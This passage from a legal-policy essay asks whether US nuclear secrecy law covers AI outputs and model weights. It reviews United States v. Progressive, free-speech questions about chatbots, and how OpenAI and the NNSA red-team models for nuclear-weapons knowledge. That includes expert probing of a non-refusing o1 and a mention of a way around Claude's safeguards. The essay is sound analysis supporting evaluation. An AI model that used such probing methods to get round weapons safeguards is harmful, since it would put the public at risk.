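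A court might well limit this offence to secrets that people learn through their government work, which is probably what Congress intended. But the Attorney General can seek an injunction against any violation of the Act, even one that carries only a small fine. Section 2277 might be the government's easiest way to get an injunction against a developer with federal contracts, because the government would not have to show that the developer expected anyone to misuse the data.

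### Closed models and open weights

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights may themselves be born secret if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. They suggest that this might apply to the whole model or only to the weights that account for the nuclear information. The developer of a closed model can try to stop it from revealing the information by using filters. If the developer succeeds, they think perhaps only the outputs are born secret.

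The wording of the law gives some support to the view that the Act covers what an AI model says or stores. Section 2274 covers any document, plan or "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". (Its list also includes a "model", but in 1954 Congress meant a physical one.) DOE's regulation defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If a model can reproduce classified information stored in its weights, the weights fit that definition.

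The fact that nobody can read the weights does not help the developer. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, comparing them to object code, which machines run and people do not normally read. Secrecy law is about whether somebody can extract the information, and a scrambled copy of a secret document is still a copy. The difficulty of reading weights also counts against the suggestion that only some of them are secret. Researchers largely do not understand how models work inside, so they could not reliably separate the secret numbers from the rest.

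Zhang and Henderson's distinction between closed and open models is less convincing. A filter usually checks the questions and answers without changing the model's weights. If the weights contain a secret, they still contain it on a guarded server, just as a secret document remains secret inside a safe. The filter is relevant to disclosure, which is a different part of the offence. The developer of a closed model holds the information but tries not to disclose it, while the developer of an open-weight model gives it to anyone who downloads the file.

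On this view, a company with a closed model could be storing Restricted Data on computers that DOE has never approved, and sending that data to another company whenever it rents extra computing power. This would not be a crime under section 2274 without a guilty state of mind, but DOE could reasonably ask the company to protect the model's weights better.

#### Stored secrets and the ability to derive them

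A model can derive a design without already containing it, just as a good physicist can solve a new problem without already knowing the solution. If the ability to derive a secret made a model's weights Restricted Data, every sufficiently capable general-purpose model would be a nuclear secret, including those that hospitals and schools use. A court would try hard to avoid that result.

The word "reveals" in DOE's regulation might still be broad enough to cover it. The line is also hard to draw in practice, because a model can produce the same answer from memory, reasoning or a mixture of both, and testing its outputs will not always show which. As models get better at research, more of the difficult cases will probably come from reasoning, where the claim that weights are born secret is weakest.

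#### Releasing the weights

It is easier to show that an open-weight developer had the state of mind the Act requires, at least if the developer knows that the weights contain a secret. A chatbot's developer may know nothing about the one user who receives an answer, but a developer that posts weights on a public website makes them available to everyone and can be fairly sure that foreign governments will download them. In this respect, releasing weights resembles publishing a magazine article.

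DOE's regulation also requires anyone who generates or possesses "matter that potentially contains" Restricted Data, and intends to make it public, to have DOE review it first. This rule could apply to the release of model weights. A developer could ask for a review before publishing them, though the rule sets no deadline for it. If the developer skipped the review, the government could seek an injunction for breach of the regulation. The developer would reply that it had no reason to think its weights contained anything secret, which might be true if nobody had tested the model.

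Acting before a model's release matters because there may be no remedy afterwards. In 2026 the federal government acted against two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after their release. Commenting on those actions in July, the law firm Paul, Weiss warned that acting after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the White House's voluntary review of new models leaves out open-weight models.

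### One conversation and three parties

Suppose a graduate student uploads several published papers to a chatbot and asks what they imply together, and the answer includes an insight into weapon design that is not stated in any of the papers.

On a literal reading of the Act, the insight is Restricted Data, because it concerns the design of atomic weapons and DOE has not declassified it. The rule on association supports this reading. If DOE's own scientists had the same idea in 1960, DOE can say it has been secret ever since. If the idea is new, the student and the developer can argue that it is not classified until the Secretary signs. They cannot tell which is true, because the people who know cannot comment.

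The student commits no crime by reading the answer, because he does not mean to injure the United States or help another country. An agent of a foreign government who asked the same question for either purpose could go to prison for life. If the student posts the insight on his blog, he communicates it to the public, and he is guilty under section 2274(b) if he had reason to believe that somebody would use it against the United States or to help a foreign country. He probably had no such reason if he did not realise what he had found, but if he wrote that the insight would save a weapons programme years of work, that statement would be evidence that he had reason to believe this.

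When the developer's computers wrote and sent the answer, no employee had seen it, so the company is very unlikely to have committed an offence. Now suppose that its monitoring system flags the conversation, and an employee with a physics degree reads it and is worried. The company now knows of a possible problem, though it still cannot be sure that the insight is correct or secret. If it emails the conversation to an outside expert for an opinion, it may itself be disclosing Restricted Data. The safest course is to restrict access to the record, block similar answers and contact DOE. If DOE confirms the problem and the company does nothing, it could face prosecution when another user gets the same insight.

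The case looks different if the student used an open-weight model on his own computer. The developer never sees the conversation and cannot block the next one. The student downloaded the weights from a website where a separate company hosts them. That company possesses the weights and sends copies to anyone who asks, but it is hard to argue that the weights contained this insight, because the student supplied the papers and the model did the reasoning on his machine. If the hosting company also ran the model for him, its computers would have produced the answer, and it would be in much the same position as the developer of a closed model.

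Hosting companies often rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it would not protect them from prosecution here because it does not limit federal criminal law. Their real defence is that they did not know the model could produce a secret. DOE could write to the hosting company and ask it to take the weights down, but it would have to explain that the file can produce a secret when somebody gives it the right papers. DOE could hardly identify those papers without revealing how to produce the secret. Even if the company complied, the student and everyone else who had downloaded the model would still have their copies.

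## Whether a court would enforce the law: United States v. Progressive

If the Department of Energy (DOE) asked a judge to stop a chatbot from revealing a weapon design, its lawyers would rely on *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, in which a federal judge issued an injunction in March 1979 that stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It is the one case with a detailed opinion on using the Atomic Energy Act against a publisher. The case is good evidence that a judge might grant such an order quickly, but much weaker evidence that the order would survive an appeal, because the government dropped the suit before an appeals court could rule.

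### How the case began

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, hired the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland had a degree in economics, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had never held a security clearance. He pieced his account together over six months, visiting weapons plants with DOE's permission and interviewing government employees. He usually told them who he was and what he was writing. Somebody may have leaked classified ideas to him, deliberately or by accident, so the article is an imperfect example of what a person can learn from public sources.

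DOE was uneasy early on. In October 1978, Representative Ronald Dellums sent the department some of Morland's questions about plutonium production, and it classified them.

Day and Morland hoped that demystifying the weapons would make the public more critical of them and help the cause of disarmament. Day sent drafts to outside readers, and one draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years Rathjens had challenged his graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. He telephoned the magazine and urged it not to publish. When the editors dismissed his request, he sent his copy to DOE.

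The editors also sent DOE the article themselves. According to Judge Robert Warren's findings of fact, it arrived on 27 February 1979 with a letter from Day asking the department to verify its technical accuracy. DOE's reviewers replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data. The editors turned down an offer to help rewrite that part, and the government sued on 8 March. The only federal judge in Madison, the magazine's home city, was a friend of the magazine and withdrew, so the case went to Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order. He said he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

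### The evidence and the defence

Both sides argued the facts through sworn written statements, and no lawyer cross-examined an expert. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that a panel of experts advise the court, but Warren thought it would only add to the expert opinions he had already received.

The government's witnesses included the Secretaries of State and Defense and several weapon scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe impressed Warren most. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had cut parts of Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe swore that sizeable parts of Morland's text described the weapon's essential design, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's programmes knew it.

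Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore for the defence that any competent physicist could work out the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, then unexpectedly came to the defence's support. He had evaluated the devices in a 1962 series of nuclear tests, so he could dispute the government's technical claims from direct knowledge.

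The most important statements were classified. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances so that they could read them, but Morland and the editors refused because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. The lawyers therefore could not discuss these statements with their clients. Morland, the only person on the defence side who knew how he had reached each conclusion, could not see what the government had written about him.

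The defence's first and probably best argument was that the Constitution barred the order, because the country was at peace and the harm was conjectural. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Justice Stewart wrote that a court could stop publication only if it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In its filings against *The Progressive*, the government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner. A country that read the article would still have needed years of work and a large industry to build one.

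The defence also read the Atomic Energy Act narrowly. It argued that if any diligent person could find the information, and other governments already had it or could get it, the editors had no reason to believe that printing it would injure the United States. The lawyers cited *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which Judge Learned Hand held that the Espionage Act did not cover public information. They also argued that the Atomic Energy Act did not authorise a prior restraint, or was unconstitutional if it did.

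Three days before the hearing, James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*'s chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) how new the government's theory was. Under it, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from a government file.

Finally, the editors believed that publication would do good. Knoll swore that it would show that American security did not depend on "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". Warren answered that he could find no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was right about most debates over nuclear weapons, but his answer does not quite address Knoll's point. Knoll wanted to prove that an amateur could find the secret, and an article that only asserted this would not have proved it.

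Much of the press did not support *The Progressive*. The *Washington Post* called the case "a real First Amendment loser" and told the magazine to forget about publishing. Even Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. Many editors feared that the magazine would lose and set a precedent that would restrict every other publication.

### Warren's reasoning

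Warren shared some of that fear. On 26 March he offered the two sides mediation by a panel of two weapon scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, who would have had ten days to agree on deletions. The magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, refused because the editors would not bargain over their First Amendment rights, according to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren then issued the preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

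Judge Warren began from the heavy presumption against any prior restraint. But the Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that there was a narrow exception for wartime secrets such as the sailing dates of troopships. Warren reasoned that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers, and that a nuclear war could begin without warning. He therefore treated technical information about the hydrogen bomb like information about troop movements in wartime, even though the country was at peace.

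Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case in three ways. The papers contained history that was between three and twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason why they threatened national security, beyond some embarrassment. And in Progressive, Congress had passed a specific statute against the disclosure. The second distinction understates how hard it was for the government to win in 1971, since Justice Stewart thought publication would probably harm the national interest and still voted to allow it. The statute is a better ground, because it meant that Warren was enforcing a judgement by Congress and not just the executive's opinion. But a statute cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids, and Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute.

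Warren accepted that parts of the article were already public, but he gave weight to the skill it took to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and guess well. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many good scientists, but that it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. To show how a missing idea can hold back research, he described a French team in the late 1930s whose equations left out something that later seemed elementary. No physicist noticed the omission for about a year.

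This part of the opinion is the most relevant to AI. In 1979 few people had the patience and judgement to do what Morland did, and Warren treated that scarcity as a reason the public facts were not yet dangerous on their own. A capable model can supply the patience and some of the judgement to anyone who asks. A court that followed Warren would therefore have more reason to worry about the model, but also to doubt that suppressing any one account would protect the secret.

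As Zhang and Henderson point out, Warren more or less assumed that the editors had "reason to believe," although the editors sincerely disagreed with the government's experts. Yet elsewhere in the opinion he wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite views about the case. If so, it is hard to see why the editors had to accept the government's view of the danger over Kidder's and Postol's.

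Warren decided by weighing the two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but later judges could correct that, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

Judges deciding on preliminary injunctions ordinarily compare the harm from each possible error, and a disclosed secret cannot be recovered. But Warren compared the size of the two harms and paid little attention to how likely they were. His findings supported only the claim that the article could speed up some country's programme. Nuclear annihilation would have required that country to finish the bomb, build a nuclear force and start a war it would not otherwise have started. If a remote chance of catastrophe is enough to justify an injunction, the government wins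 every such case, however weak its evidence about the particular text.

### How suppression spread the secret

The lawsuit prompted other people to search. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found two laboratory reports on weapon development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and visitors had been able to read them for several years. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the supposed secret was already in a public library.

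Warren refused on 15 June, although both sides agreed that one report contained all three concepts the government considered essential. Following an appeals court's 1975 decision on the CIA, he held that classified information enters the public domain only by official disclosure, and that a clerical mistake did not count. He could not tell whether any foreign agent had read the reports. The result was strained, because the Act excludes "declassified" data from Restricted Data and makes no exception for mistakes.

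He also dismissed newspaper and magazine articles that had appeared since March, some of them prompted by the case, as too speculative. He saw a marked difference between specifying the three concepts precisely and merely mentioning many ideas that might or might not matter. The same distinction could help an AI developer whose model gives ten inconsistent answers to a question about weapons, but it would hurt one whose model reliably gives the right answer.

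Meanwhile the government was confirming Morland's work in its own court filings. On 25 April a group of scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that official statements, including one by the Secretary of Defense, had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. DOE classified the letter about a month later, but the scientists had already sent copies to major newspapers. On 11 June *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed excerpts. DOE got a court order against further publication, and two days later the students printed the whole letter.

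Another copy reached Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first entrant whose design DOE classified. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had deduced from public sources and including a design of his own, and sent copies to several newspapers. DOE declared the letter classified and obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not under any order, printed the letter.

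The government then moved to dismiss its cases as moot. On 1 October, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals from Warren's rulings without an opinion. Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue. A month later he published corrections based partly on Hansen's letter and one of the misfiled reports, so the lawsuit had helped him make the article more accurate.

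The injunction kept the article out of print for more than six months, and Warren was right that time can matter when a country is trying to build a weapon. North Korea says it has tested a hydrogen bomb, but whether any new country has built one since 1979 is disputed. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped any country do so. But in seeking this modest delay, the government had turned an article in a small magazine into national news, and its highest officials had vouched for the article's accuracy.

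### What the precedent is worth

Warren was a trial judge, so his opinion binds no other court, though other trial judges may follow his reasoning. He was also ruling only on a preliminary injunction, and the case never went to trial, where the written evidence he used could have been tested.

The Progressive wanted a ruling from a higher court. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, published in the same issue as Morland's article, the magazine's editors wrote that they were fighting the government's attempt to have the case declared moot and to keep some of the court papers secret permanently. They never got the ruling, which might have gone for or against them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty to restrict dangerous AI research, suggests that if the case had continued, the Supreme Court might have decided whether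 the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment. No court has decided that question since.

In an encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Parker (2009) considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for judicial decisions on classification. When the government dropped the case, The Harvard Crimson welcomed the news in *At Last* but worried about the precedent for prior restraint that remained. The opinion has little legal authority, but it matters more in practice, because a judge who faces an urgent request to stop the release of a weapon design will find only one earlier decision on the subject, in which the government won.

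Warren's alternative ground makes the opinion even less useful on born secrecy, because he would have granted the injunction without the Atomic Energy Act. A later court could accept his result and still reject the doctrine. It could hold that the First Amendment allows the government to stop publication of a working weapon design, but not to control every private calculation about nuclear energy from the moment somebody makes it.

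A prosecution after publication would face a lower constitutional barrier than an injunction. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White voted against the injunction but suggested that the government might still prosecute the newspapers. The Supreme Court has also deferred to the government on national security in more recent speech cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a law against giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. That law covers help coordinated with a listed group, which is very different from publishing to the general public, but the decision makes it hard to argue that the First Amendment always protects technical advice.

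### Enforcement since 1979

In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for alleged violations during the *Progressive* and *Daily Californian* cases. Two congressional subcommittees held hearings on the affair, but Congress did not change the doctrine.

Prosecutors have since used the Act's disclosure offences against people with inside knowledge who dealt secretly with supposed foreign agents. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, offered to help Venezuela develop nuclear weapons. He was dealing with an undercover FBI agent who posed as a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni pleaded guilty in 2013, admitting that he had passed on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would benefit Venezuela. In January 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. His wife, who had also worked at the laboratory, received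 a year and a day.

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, tried to sell Restricted Data about American submarine reactors to a foreign government, but was in fact dealing with the FBI. He and his wife Diana, who kept watch while he delivered some of the material, pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data. In November 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years and her to more than 21. The lesser offence under section 2274 carries at most ten years, so sentences this long were possible only under the part of the section that requires intent.

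DOE treated Kenneth Ford very differently. Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, submitted his memoir *Building the H Bomb* to the department for review. Officials asked him to cut about a tenth of it. He made a few small changes but kept the other material they wanted cut, which he considered already public. He published the book in 2015, and DOE took no public legal action.

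Ford and Mascheroni had both held clearances, so insider status alone does not explain why they were treated differently. Ford published openly, had no foreign customer and was writing about events sixty years earlier. A lawsuit would also have drawn readers' attention to the tenth of the book that DOE objected to. DOE may have learned from the 1979 case that objecting in court can do more harm than leaving a disputed paragraph in print.

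An AI developer whose model leaks a design by accident resembles Ford more than Mascheroni or the Toebbes. Prosecution seems unlikely unless the developer ignores a specific warning, but a later administration could reverse the government's policy of restraint. The record also provides little evidence about injunctions, because the government has not recently faced a private publisher whose text it considered as dangerous as Morland's.

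### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

On appeal in 1979, the government argued that the First Amendment did not protect technical data at all. The appeals court never ruled on this argument, which would be hard to win now. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when the information was sales data about prescriptions. That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because no person composes the answer.

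Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative, letting the government decide what a model may say, would be worse. In *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, focuses instead on what the developer does, and counts the developer's choice of training data, instructions to the model and filters as protected expression.

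FIRE's argument is stronger for a chatbot's ordinary answers than for a leaked weapon design. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for weapon designs, and adds filters to block them, has expressed a wish that the model not answer. If the model reveals a design anyway, the answer contradicts the developer's expression, and the developer would have little to defend except its general freedom to run the chatbot.

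In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, because the company had not persuaded her that a language model's words qualify. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The plaintiff, whose son had killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

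A ruling of 5 August 2026 on social media feeds points in a similar direction. Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's limits on feeds for minors, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, because the algorithms reflect users' interests and do not express the platforms' views. An AI developer could not easily use that reasoning or escape it, because a chatbot follows its user's lead, as a feed does, but also writes new sentences.

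Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that some of what developers do is expressive, but not everything is speech. A court might not need to settle that general question for nuclear secrets, because if users have a right to receive information, some First Amendment protection applies whoever the speaker is. A court may still override that protection, as Warren did when he suppressed Morland's article, which nobody doubted was speech.

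The first binding decisions will probably come from ordinary lawsuits. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. It compares them to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose errors had left two readers needing liver transplants. The court did not want to frighten people out of sharing ideas. But it also compared aeronautical charts to products such as a compass, and suggested that faulty software might count as a product too. If courts treat chatbots as products, like the charts, developers will lose much of the protection that book publishers have.

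Some AI systems also act, by sending orders or running machines. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* applies *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to such systems. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. Under *O'Brien*, the government may regulate an act that also carries a message if its reason for doing so is unrelated to the message. This test would let the government stop a model from buying controlled equipment for someone building a weapon. It would do little to justify stopping a model from explaining a weapon's design, because the harm comes from what the explanation communicates.

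### Whether published weights are protected

Model weights are harder still to classify as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect them, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats the protection of software in general as an open question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Researchers also exchange weights, but people don't read them to learn someone else's ideas.

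A closer comparison is a dispute over files for 3D-printing guns. The State Department had used export rules to order the company Defense Distributed to take such files offline, and in 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend that policy while the case continued. The court reasoned that the company's loss of rights would be temporary if it later won, but files posted in the meantime would stay online forever. This reasoning closely resembles Warren's disparity of risk, though the weapon is much less destructive. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a file that contains a nuclear secret, without first deciding whether weights are speech.

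### How an order against a chatbot provider would differ

In June 2026 the federal government restricted two AI models over cybersecurity, not nuclear secrets. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not easily tell who was a foreign national, so it cut off everyone (Forrest, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, 2026). Its customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

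The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said that the concern was a narrow way around the model's safeguards and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the most important legal questions in AI now all concern the First Amendment.

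DOE would have to ask a judge for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, which would make its action more open than the June order. Warren could read one finished article, and the government asked only for certain passages to come out, but a judge dealing with a chatbot would have no finished text to read. Federal court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and a description precise enough to tell the company which answers to block might contain the secret.

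The judge could seal the order, but the AI company's engineers would still have to carry it out. The magazine could obey by not printing an article, whereas the engineers would have to change the model or its filters and then test whether the change worked. They could hardly do that without knowing what to look for. If the company's lawyers were the only people on its side with clearances, as the magazine's lawyers were in 1979, they could not explain the problem to the engineers. DOE would probably need to clear some of the engineers or send its own experts.

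If the judge instead ordered the company to shut the model down, the company could easily comply, but the order would be far too broad. Warren restrained a few technical passages in one article. A shutdown would stop millions of lawful conversations to prevent a handful of unlawful ones, and users who had nothing to do with nuclear weapons could complain that they had lost access to information. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to close TikTok to its American users, but largely because Congress was worried about China collecting their data, not about what they said. An order to keep a model from revealing a weapon design would be aimed at content.

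A narrow order to block particular answers should be easier to defend than Judge Warren's injunction against The Progressive, if DOE can find a way to write it. The magazine wanted to print the details and believed that doing so would benefit the public. Few AI companies would claim an interest in supplying weapon designs, so a court could protect the secret without suppressing an argument that anyone wanted to make.

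The same lack of interest makes a test case unlikely. *The Progressive* went to court on principle, whereas a large AI company would probably accept DOE's request and change its filters without telling the public that its model had ever been able to give the answer. DOE would also have a reason to avoid court, because a lawsuit would prompt people to probe the model, much as Rotow and Hansen went looking in 1979.

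## How developers and the government test models for nuclear weapons knowledge

An AI company can fix a leak quietly only if someone finds it first, but it cannot properly test its own model for nuclear secrets. Since 2024, NNSA staff have tested some of Anthropic's models in a secure computing environment. The arrangement is voluntary and its results are secret. It is unclear whether the testing has continued since a political dispute in February 2026.

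### Why a company cannot write the test

Testing a model's knowledge requires questions with correct answers. A biologist can usually find the answers in journals or check them in a laboratory. For nuclear weapons, the most useful questions are those that public sources don't answer or answer incorrectly, and the correct answers are likely to be Restricted Data.

DOE gives Restricted Data only to people who have the right clearance and need it for their work, and must also approve the computers that hold the data. Most AI companies have neither cleared staff nor approved computers. If a company paid physicists to work out the answers to test questions, they might create Restricted Data. A retired weapon designer is not allowed to tell a new employer whether a model's answers are right.

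Even grading a model's answers is sensitive. If a weapons laboratory told a company which of its model's answers were correct, that could turn doubtful text into confirmed secrets, which the company would then be holding on ordinary computers.

The questions can be secret too, because a weapon scientist who asks about one property of a material reveals that the property matters. A question typed into an ordinary chatbot goes to the developer's servers, so the government needs its own copy of the model on computers where it can keep both the questions and the answers secret.

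### What OpenAI could test without secrets

OpenAI ran into these limits in 2024 when it tested o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. In the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and safety tests, OpenAI reported that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with DOE.

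In the main test, nine experts on radiological and nuclear weapons tried, in conversation, to get help with weapons from a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the experts, and OpenAI screened them for experience in industry and government. Before the test, they passed a 20-question quiz on the company's risk levels.

The experts at first rated four of the 42 conversations as high risk or above, but other experts reviewed those four and lowered the ratings. In the final ratings, 32 conversations were low risk and 10 were medium. OpenAI also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and harder questions on expert and tacit knowledge. The version with safeguards refused every prompt that the experts had rated medium or high. OpenAI concluded, from unclassified information only, that this version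 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

In four conversations, experts disagreed about whether the model's help was dangerous, and OpenAI settled the matter by asking more experts. An expert who recognised a real secret in an answer could not lawfully have explained to the others why it was dangerous. The lower ratings may well have been right, but OpenAI could not establish that through a process limited to unclassified information.

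Multiple-choice questions have a different weakness. They test whether a model knows nuclear engineering, but thousands of reactor engineers know it too, and most of them could not design a weapon. A good score therefore reveals little about the risk, although a poor one would have been reassuring. Newer models are also far more capable than o1.

### Bringing the model to the testers

Anthropic and the NNSA dealt with the problem by having people who already knew the secrets test the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The company worked with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was to run until February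 2025 and also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic has since dated the formal partnership to February 2024, so the two sides may have signed an agreement two months before testing started. NNSA staff tested Claude for about a year before they and Anthropic began building defences together. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the hardest part was that the NNSA had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, rather than anything technical.

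| Information | NNSA | Anthropic | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge behind the tests | Holds it | Does not receive it | Does not receive it |
| Test results | Holds them | Receives high-level metrics and guidance | Receives nothing |
| Signs that a conversation may be dangerous | Wrote a list | Has the list, which the NNSA wrote so that it could share it | Does not have the list |
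| Real conversations with Claude | Worked with artificial examples instead | Holds them | Does not see them |

Anthropic used the list of warning signs to build its nuclear classifier. The list was a sensible compromise because a company can use it to identify worrying conversations without learning which answers are correct.

The timing of the tests was less satisfactory. Anthropic had already released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, months before the pilot was due to end. Testing a model after its release can improve the safeguards on it and its successors, but it cannot prevent the release. A year of testing is also long compared with the time between new models. Anthropic introduced at least five more between February and September 2026.

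#### What the system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the clearest account of what the NNSA shares with developers. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results. The agency gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", which help them develop safety measures together.

This makes one of the card's conclusions hard to assess. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not reach CBRN-4, its threshold at the time for helping a state's weapons programme. The card lists ten evaluations for CBRN weapons, all about biology. The NNSA's unpublished findings may have supported the nuclear part of the conclusion, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

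Anthropic itself may not know much more. A company that learns only that its model did badly in some broad area can block the whole area, add the safeguards the NNSA suggests, and wait for the next result. But it cannot study the dangerous answers to see how the model produced them, as it could with a faulty answer about biology or software.

### The memorandum of October 2024

In October 2024 President Biden tried to make this kind of testing routine government work through a national security memorandum on AI. It called on DOE and other agencies to run safety tests in classified settings and gave the NNSA a role in testing for nuclear risks. Because the memorandum instructed agencies and did not require developers to hand over their models, the NNSA still depended on willing companies.

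It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in effect. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the memorandum was a separate document. A president can withdraw it without Congress's approval, and agencies could neglect it even if it remains in effect.

Soon after the 2024 election, Axios reported uncertainty about whether the government's testing partnerships would continue under the new president. The NNSA partnership did continue at first, and the classifier announcement came seven months into Trump's term.

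Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up the voluntary reviews of new models, may now be the more important document. The government can vet a model for up to 30 days before release, but about a month after the order it had not finished developing the vetting system, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). If the NNSA has only 30 days, it will need its questions and secure computers ready before the model arrives.

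### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

A dispute over military contracts disrupted the partnership in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

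Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an agency spokesperson's response that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not make clear whether the review covered the nuclear tests, and testing a product for danger is not obviously a "use" of it.

If the NNSA did stop testing, the decision made little sense as a security measure. The public could still use Claude, so any nuclear risk from the model would have remained, and the government would have lost its means of measuring it. Any distrust of the company would have given officials more reason to test the model.

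The dispute shows how fragile a voluntary arrangement is. Either side can end it for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, and no statute requires anyone to replace it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls the dispute a lesson for everyone who works on AI and nuclear issues. The report mostly covers AI in nuclear command systems, but its proposal for regular channels between the government, developers and the national laboratories, including a way to report incidents, would also help with testing.

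#### What the courts decided

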